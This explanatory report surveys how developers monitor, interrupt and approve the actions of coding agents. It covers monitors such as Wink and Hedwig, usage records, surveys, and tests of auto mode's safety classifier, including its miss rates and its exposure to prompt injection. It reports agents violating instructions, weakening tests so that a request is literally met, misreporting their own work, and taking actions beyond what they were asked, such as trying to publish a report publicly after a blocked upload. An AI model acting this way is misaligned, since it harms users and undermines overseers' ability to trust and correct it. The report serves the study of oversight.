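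The shares add up to more than 29.2% because one run can have several faults. They are also estimates, since Nanda and colleagues allowed up to 20% of a classifier's alarms to be false and do not report how many faults the classifiers missed.

Loops were the rarest of the four. They appeared in 2.18% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% with Claude Opus 4.5, even though Opus was the stronger model and followed instructions better. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so current rates may differ.

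Wink works alongside the agent in four steps:

1. At fixed intervals, every five steps in one experiment, it sends the record of the run to a separate model.
2. That model decides whether the record shows misbehaviour and, if so, which kind.
3. Wink writes short guidance about what the agent should and should not do.
4. After the agent's next action, Wink adds the guidance to the conversation. The user does not see it.

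The agent keeps working during the check, so Wink does not slow it down, but the guidance can arrive after the agent has moved on. In one run, the user asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. Wink reminded it of the instruction, and the agent used the tool. An exact-match detector would have missed this because the agent was not repeating itself.

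### What Wink changed in production

Nanda and colleagues tested Wink on live traffic for 15 days, turning it on for half of the traffic. With Wink on, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Running time also fell by 4.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Wink trial provides unusually direct evidence on whether automation can replace human interrupts. The effect was small, with engineers making about 96 interventions with Wink for every 100 without it. That average includes sessions where nothing went wrong, so the reduction may have been larger in sessions where Wink acted. The trial does not show which interventions disappeared or whether the finished code was better.

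The paper's headline result is larger. After a single intervention, the agent recovered in 90.93% of 5,194 runs. It recovered in 79.07% of the 5,360 runs with several interventions, and in only 73.78% of those that involved loops and other reasoning problems. But these figures have no comparison group, and some agents would have recovered without intervention. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already corrected itself. A run that fails to recover is also more likely to receive a second intervention, which removes it from the single-intervention group and raises that group's recovery rate.

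A model also judged the recoveries by reading the next 15 steps. The team checked tens of these judgements by hand and found that about one in seven of the supposed recoveries had been misjudged.

A separate experiment compared 711 runs in which Wink only looked for misbehaviour with 759 in which it also sent guidance. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks without guidance and 15.14% with it. The statistical test treated every check as independent, although there were more than five per run on average, so the result is probably less certain than the reported significance suggests.

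The team also examined a sample of failed recoveries. The agent ignored the guidance in 37% of them and ended the task too early in another 22%. Like a typed "stop", Wink's corrections work only if the model follows them, so a cap or a hard stop is still necessary for an agent that doesn't.

The only tests of Wink took place at Meta, whose engineers use more than a thousand internal tools that few other companies have. Wink's guidance can also create work for people, because agents that had departed from their instructions sometimes responded to it by ending the turn and asking the user what to do.

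### Agents that decide when to ask

An agent can make an interrupt unnecessary by asking a question at the right moment, but the question also interrupts the developer. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose that an agent send a message only if its expected benefit outweighs the disruption to the developer. They cite research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug. Suppose a wrong guess would waste an hour, and a question would prevent it. If the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, asking saves 6 minutes on average, but the developer loses at least 10. At 30%, asking saves 18 minutes on average, which justifies the interruption.

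Bui and Evangelopoulos found no public documentation that any of the five deployed coding systems they compared calculates such a cost. Their own proposal has no measured results yet.

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a prototype that learns from the user's past decisions when to ask for input. They first surveyed 21 engineers who use coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

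Hedwig separates strict rules from preferences. If the user forbids changes to a folder, the software blocks them regardless of the model's output. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, such as the size of the change, its effect on security and the user's earlier approvals and refusals. In the demonstration, Hedwig carried out actions that scored above 0.90 without comment, carried out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later review, and asked first about anything below 0.20. Three refusals on one file make it more cautious with that file, and five approvals on another make it less cautious there. The user can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to a public API, without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

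Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They gave Hedwig an artificial history of decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which changes needed a question.

| Developer | Questions needed | Hedwig asked | Claude Code asked |
|---|---|---|---|
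| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig missed nothing important to the cautious developer but interrupted the permissive one unnecessarily. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary approval prompts, and each result comes from a single run, so Shukla and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. No real developer took part. When they presented Hedwig in May 2026, they had yet to run a controlled user study that would measure both task completion and the burden of interruptions.

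Hedwig learns from approvals and relaxes its checks for users who approve at least 90% of actions, a rate that Claude Code's users already exceed on average. A typical user might therefore qualify as permissive by clicking "yes" out of habit, and Hedwig would then ask for her approval less often because she had stopped paying attention. The artificial histories could not reveal this risk. Hedwig also does not yet consider whether a change can be undone.

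### Which interrupts a rule can replace

Automatic stops can replace a human interrupt if the problem is visible in the record of the run and a delay in stopping wastes only time and money. Identical retries, invalid tool calls and runaway bills meet both conditions. The programmer does not have to watch for them, but someone still has to fix the cause, for example by starting a database that the tests need.

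Automatic stops can catch only some departures from instructions. Wink could correct the agent that skipped the review tool because the user had named the tool. If the user asks only for passing tests and the agent weakens the tests, there is no repetition to detect and the request is literally met. A /goal check that counts passing tests would accept the result.

These rules are unlikely to catch a harmful command, because it may occur only once and use few tokens. If a monitor checks every five steps and the agent runs a command every four seconds, up to 20 seconds pass before the next check begins. A deletion can finish long before that, so it still requires a permission rule or an approval prompt beforehand.

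A monitor also can't detect a reason to stop that exists only outside the run. If a colleague has already repaired the login code, the agent's work may look sound, and only someone who knows about that repair has a reason to press Esc.

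## Usage records and surveys: when developers interrupt agents

Users interrupt coding agents in roughly one turn in 20, according to two large sets of usage records, and experienced users of Claude Code do so in about one turn in 11. Anthropic published the larger set in February 2026, in the study of agent autonomy that also supplied the earlier figures on check-ins. Stanford University researchers built the other from sessions that programmers make public. Agents ask questions more often than people interrupt them in one set but not in the other. Neither set records what users were thinking, but a survey of 203 developers helps explain why they interrupt.

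### New and experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic studied millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on its models. Only the Claude Code records are useful for studying interrupts, because Anthropic can follow those sessions from start to finish. For the other agents, it sees individual tool calls and cannot reliably join them into sessions. Claude classified the records, and Anthropic's staff checked its labels against internal data where they could, because privacy rules kept them from reading users' sessions.

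A typical turn is short, which leaves little time for an interrupt, and the median length barely changed over several months. The longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to a peak in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. It suggests two possible reasons for the later decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

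Anthropic then compared users by how many sessions they had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, experienced users still leave more than 90% of turns alone, so they do not intervene much more often than new users. The increase looks larger when counted by session. If a session has ten turns, each with the same independent chance of an interrupt, raising that chance from 5% to 9% raises the share of sessions with at least one interrupt from 40% to 61%.

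Anthropic also had Claude work out the reasons for 500,000 interrupts and for the agent's own stops.

| Why users interrupt | Share | Why Claude stops itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
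| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

In at least 14% of the interrupts, the user wasn't reacting to a fault in the agent's work but already had enough help or wanted to do the next step by hand. The table has no category for preventing damage. Interrupts of that kind could be among the 32% that the listed reasons don't cover, or they could be counted under another reason. For example, a user who types "wrong database" after pressing Esc might well be counted as supplying a correction. Claude also inferred the reasons from the conversation, and users often press Esc without saying why.

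### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic attributes the two increases to a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop one. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene, and it advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. Because Anthropic sells agents, it has an interest in that conclusion, so the other explanations deserve careful examination.

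Anthropic itself suggests two possible reasons why experienced users and beginners supervise agents differently. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of who is supervising. Beginners may have approved each action only because Claude Code's default settings at the time required it. Auto mode has since become the default for most sessions, so beginners today may start out working the way experienced users did in early 2026.

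Longer turns could also raise the interrupt rate per turn. Suppose a beginner's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last two. In 200 minutes of work, the beginner interrupts 10 of 200 turns (5%), and the experienced user interrupts 9 of 100 (9%). The experienced user's rate per turn is almost twice as high, although she interrupts slightly less often per minute.

The experienced users may also have differed from casual users from the start. The comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. If these heavy users were different to begin with, the curves reflect who keeps using the tool as well as how users change with experience.

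The two averages also don't prove that the people who auto-approve are the people who interrupt. Suppose experienced users run 40% of their sessions on auto-approve and never interrupt them, while in the other 60% they approve actions by hand and interrupt 15% of turns. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interrupt rate is still 9%. In that case, the sessions with the least approval would also have the least monitoring. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare interrupt rates in sessions with and without auto-approve, ideally for the same users.

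Fatigue is another possible cause. Anthropic writes in its account of building auto mode that repeated prompts lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone who turns the prompts off for that reason loses little scrutiny, but may not have started watching the screen instead.

For agents that other companies built, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic regards this as a similar pattern, but it sees only single tool calls from those agents, so it cannot tell whether people interrupted them more often to compensate for the lower involvement. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can count interrupts, users interrupt more often on complex tasks, which also fits the explanation that experienced users interrupt more because they attempt harder work. Among Anthropic's own staff, human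 interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents apparently need fewer interventions, so improvement in the models alone would not explain a rising interrupt rate among experienced users.

The shift to monitoring remains a plausible explanation for at least part of the rise in interruptions. Users can refuse a command at an approval prompt, but without prompts they have to interrupt the agent to object. However, the records contain key presses and no measure of attention, so researchers cannot tell a user who watched for ten minutes from one who glanced up at the right moment.

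### Sessions that programmers make public

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The programmers had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that logs each session and links it to the resulting code. The sessions date from January to September 2026, and about 69% of them used Claude Code. The researchers calculated the rates of interrupts and questions for Claude Code alone so they could compare their results with Anthropic's.

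Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let the turn finish and then pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Most people corrected the agent by reviewing what it had done. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, so users usually didn't have to wait long for a turn to finish.

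In one interrupt from the collection, the user had asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the original request word for word.

Many interrupts came before the agent had changed anything. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends plan mode and presents a finished plan, though that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These interrupts worked more like refusing approval than like an emergency stop, and the speed of the stop mechanism hardly mattered because no command was running.

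Developers interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code it had written, while the rate of later pushback stayed at roughly 46%. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice called vibe coding. Developers in these sessions objected about as often as those who wrote part of the code themselves.

The pushback figure is much less certain than the interrupt figure. An interrupt leaves a marker in Claude Code's log, but a model had to judge whether each later message was pushback. Baumann and colleagues tested that model on 100 messages that two people had labelled, and it agreed with them in 79% of cases. If its errors mostly ran in one direction, the true rate could be many points higher or lower. Under its instructions, a change of mind also counted as a correction, so a user who writes "on second thought, skip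 the tests" has pushed back even if the agent did exactly what she asked.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, defines pushback differently, to include both interrupts and refused tool calls. Under that definition, the comparable figure from Baumann and colleagues would be the combined 50.2%. "Pushback" rates of 46% and 50% may therefore describe the same behaviour.

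Some interrupts are missing from the collection. Entire.io publishes a log only when the programmer commits code, so if she stops the agent, abandons its work and closes the program, the session may never appear. The agent did worst in these missing sessions. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out probably inflates their estimates of success, and it probably lowers the measured interrupt rate too.

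### What programmers correct

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what users objected to. They combined an earlier release of the Stanford collection with 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They used a model to find breakdowns that led the user to correct the agent or push back, and a second pass discarded almost half of the results as unsupported. In 38% of the remaining 16,118 breakdowns, the agent violated an explicit instruction, and in 27% it misread what the user wanted. In one case, a user asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

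In 23% of the breakdowns, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. This weakens monitoring, because a person who supervises by reading the agent's messages reads that the work is going well when it has gone wrong.

Tang and colleagues used a model to rate the severity of the breakdowns, and it classified 90.5% of them as having wasted effort and reduced trust without irreversibly damaging a system. The model matched human experts on severity only 64% of the time, so the figure is approximate. If it is roughly right, most objections concern problems that grow slowly, and correcting them late still helps.

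They also report that 91% of visible resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. This is weak evidence that agents rarely fix their own mistakes, because a resolution was visible in only 9% of the breakdowns. The study also counts a breakdown only if the user reacted to it, so it leaves out mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained.

### Whether agents ask more than people interrupt

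According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their sessions, where Claude Code asked a question in about 3% of turns and users interrupted 4.5%. Anthropic takes its result as a sign that the model limits its own autonomy when it is unsure. Baumann and colleagues warn that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance.

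| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sessions | Interactive users of Claude Code generally | Programmers who publish their logs |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% of turns |
| Questions from the agent | More common than interrupts | About 3% of turns |
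| How the researchers identified questions | Claude classified the agent's stops | Apparently by the use of a dedicated question tool |

The interrupt rates are close, especially if many of the programmers in the Stanford collection were fairly new to Claude Code. The sources differ mostly on questions.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Baumann and colleagues identify requests for clarification by the agent's use of a Claude Code tool that shows the user a question with a set of answers. This method misses questions that the agent writes as ordinary text at the end of its turn, such as "Should I update the tests as well?" Anthropic's categories seem broader, since they include stops to request a password or to get test results from the user. The gap in the Stanford records is 1.5 percentage points, so 15 plain-text questions in every 1,000 turns would close it.

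How often agents ask questions also varies with the kind of work. In the Stanford sessions, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in only 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request. Anthropic found that questions and interrupts both become more frequent as tasks become more complex, but questions increase faster. Questions could therefore outnumber interrupts in one collection and not in another because the mix of work differs, even if Claude behaved identically in both.

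The programmers also differ. The Stanford collection covers 589 users, all early adopters of a new tool who work in public, and excludes private company code. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Anthropic's records cover far more people but only one product.

Claude's models and Claude Code's defaults changed during 2026, but the rates of questions and interrupts in the Stanford sessions stayed fairly stable from January to September, so the dates explain less than one might expect. Sample composition seems to have a modest effect. Tang and colleagues quote rates of 5% for interrupts and 41% for pushback from the first Stanford release, which covered about 200 repositories.

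A fair test would apply the same definition of a question to both collections. Researchers could have people read a few hundred turns from the public sessions and count every question, in any form, that left the agent waiting for an answer. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that users interrupt about one turn in 20 and that how often Claude asks questions depends on what counts as a question.

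### Why developers say they step in

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, referrals and the paid survey service Prolific in August and September 2026, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. About half of the respondents used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. Most lived in the United States, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

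Of these developers, 57% said that they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They could choose several reasons for intervening:

| Reason | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
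| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These answers fit the usage records, in which corrections were the largest category of interrupts and violated instructions were the most common complaint. People step in mainly to get the work they asked for. However, the survey counts people rather than interrupts, so a developer who has corrected a hundred misunderstandings and stopped one deletion counts once under each reason. A third of developers may have intervened over a risky command even if such interventions are a tiny share of all interrupts.

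The 34% is also hard to interpret as a measure of danger. A low number could mean that risky commands are rare, or that permission rules or approval prompts stop them first. It would be alarming only if developers were failing to notice risky commands in time.

### When developers want the agent to ask

Only about a third of developers said they intervene over risky commands, but 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted a check-in when instructions are ambiguous. Checking in first makes sense for dangerous changes, because a late interrupt can still correct a wrong approach but can't undo a finished deletion.

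Developers' past problems with agents seem to shape these preferences. Of the developers who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had stopped an agent for using too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when either exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Developers who had seen an agent do more than they requested were also more likely to want it to ask before departing from the plan. Wu and colleagues found no significant link of this kind for risky commands.

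No single frequency of check-ins will suit every developer. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2%. The survey could not separate the sources of most of the remaining variation. Still, a tool that sets its check-ins by task alone would miss the differences between developers, which were the larger of the two effects.

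### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who read an agent's code closely approve its requests without close review. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they do this for seven types of action. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet or outside services. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

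Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily produce this difference, though the survey is too small to rule out a moderate real one. Developers can take as long as they need to review finished code, but to answer an approval prompt they have to predict in the middle of a task what a command will do. Some of the command's effects, such as sending a file to an outside server, may never appear in the code they later review.

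Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey took place at one time, and other habits could explain both answers, so it does not show that such knowledge makes people careless.

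Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to have other safeguards in place. Wu and colleagues offer a hypothesis for later research, that these developers may have moved their attention from approval to monitoring, as Anthropic proposes. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit agents' actions. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers sometimes relied on the final output and paid limited attention to the action log while the agent ran.

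Approving an action without close review can be reasonable, for example when a developer has seen the same harmless command many times. The survey had no questions about lists of pre-approved commands, so its results don't show which risky requests still reached respondents as prompts.

### The effort of watching

Most developers (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The hardest were understanding code they had not written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and coping with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Half of all respondents reported both a smaller workload and demanding supervision.

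Continuous watching would also take a lot of time. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Watching all of that would take half of a 40-hour week and cancel out much of the labour saved.

Half of the respondents said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks agreed with this somewhat more strongly. The correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and either factor could be causing the other. Still, it suggests that designers should not assume users have attention to spare.

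Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliable work, 35% seeing what the agent was doing, 34% setting limits on it, and 19% limiting and undoing its mistakes. Each of these makes it less important for the developer to react quickly.

### What an interrupt rate leaves out

Neither the records nor the survey shows how well people use the stop button. A count of interrupts is not enough to judge this, as an example with two hypothetical users shows. Each user has 1,000 turns, of which 50 are going badly wrong.

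| | Discerning user | Erratic user |
|---|---|---|
| Bad turns interrupted | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Sound turns interrupted | 45 of 950 | 80 of 950 |
| Share of all turns interrupted | 9% | 9% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |

Both users interrupt at the same rate Anthropic found among experienced users, but one misses five bad turns and the other misses 40. A researcher would have to examine the turns nobody interrupted to tell the two users apart. Later pushback reveals some misses, but not those the user never discovered or fixed by hand without mentioning them.

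It is equally hard to tell whether a particular interrupt was right. The agent might have noticed its mistake a moment later, as some of Meta's agents did before the monitor's guidance reached them. The README case seems clear because the user repeated the request unchanged. In many other cases, the session continues with a new instruction, and the record doesn't show what the agent would have done without the interrupt.

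Whether an interrupt came in time depends on when the trouble began, when the user pressed the key and when the last command took effect. The public logs could supply some of this timing. Experts could mark the first action in a session that somebody should have stopped, then count the actions that followed before the interrupt. They could also look for such actions in a random sample of turns that ran to the end, which would give a first estimate of how many bad turns people miss. But a log of the agent's tool calls would not show what happened on a remote server after the user pressed Esc.

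## Controlled experiments with people and with models

Usage records don't show the dangerous commands that people miss, but researchers can plant such a command in an experiment and count how often people catch it. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Most participants approved the planted command.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

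A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval never caused harm. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier.

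The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of the comparison can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. In the earlier clean-up example for the off-switch game, if neither reviewer refuses any good actions, a catch rate of 13.6% raises the average result from 1 to 1.8, and a rate of 89% raises it to 6.3. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused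 harmless prompts.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain the low blocking rate, since testers failed to block about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

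### How far the result applies to working developers

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The article calls the participants "professional testers", but its chart caption, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who seldom reads shell commands may not recognise a dangerous one.

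The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, although higher stakes do not reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of seven types of action. The experiment is strong evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a series of routine prompts, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate in ordinary work.

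In Anthropic's field data, developers working on their own projects approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. However, a plan can be wrong in many more ways than a command to run the tests, so some of the difference probably arises because plans more often contain something to object to.

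Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 means harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

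These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If its systems flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have caused serious harm at the same rate overall. Most users at the time had to opt in to auto mode, so those who did may have differed from other users in their projects or habits. The comparison is useful because it concerns real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower figure.

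### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes three tiers of actions in its account of building auto mode:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, but auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
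3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of subagents.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also withholds tool results because they can contain prompt injections (text an attacker plants to redirect the agent). A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

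The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reasons at more length about the actions that the first would block, which reduces that to 0.4% but also lets more dangerous actions through. Among 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

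In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history on the server. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly authorise it. A user who remembers what she meant has an advantage over the classifier, provided she reads the permission prompt.

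When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

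This fallback requires a person who may not have looked at the session for an hour to judge an action without having followed the work that led to it. If she answers as most of the testers did, she will approve it. But she may pay more attention to a rare prompt than she would after clicking through 50 routine ones. Anthropic's experiment did not test this situation.

### From an option to the default

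Auto mode began as an optional research preview for Claude Code's Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks, but recommended using it in isolated environments because its classifier might still allow some risky actions. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings file cannot turn on auto mode, so downloading someone else's code does not enable it.

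Many users had already stopped doing much of their review manually. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode can add a check for these users, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be worse for a programmer who reads each command carefully. The company still recommends that users manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

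### Tests by outsiders

How much auto mode catches depends heavily on the kind of danger in the test.

| Who ran the test | Dangerous actions | Share auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Anthropic | Real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic | Artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
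| Ji and colleagues | Actions on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

The rows come from different versions of auto mode, so comparing them does not rank the tests precisely. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, showed Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

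The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found the highest miss rate. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the action or its risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. More than a third of these never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files, which auto mode permits without review. For instance, when the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues do not regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard.

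Reviewers can also miss a danger that is inside a program the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove old build files and compile again. Depending on the project's configuration, the same command might delete only those files or might delete the source code. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

Researchers tested Anthropic's auto mode on 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request could cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. In another 102 tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither comparison measures the product exactly as customers use it, because auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model and the runs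 without approval used different software around the agent.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reviews the actual effects, such as deleted files or attempts to reach the internet, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% in the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% in the second. Caper's designers also built the second set, so others should repeat the test. The method suits local commands best, because restoring the workspace does not retrieve data that has already left it.

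Their comparison also included a system that lets a command take effect and then shows the agent what changed, so it can undo any damage. In the tasks with hidden harm, the agent undid changes in 66 of 102 runs. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. In the larger set, this system did slightly worse than no approval at all, at 21.2%. Wu, Chen and colleagues say this is because a secret cannot be recalled once sent.

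Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average when the same models ran with permission checks bypassed, so most of the result is due to the models' own resistance. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) describes a later report by a security researcher whose attacks on auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of trials.

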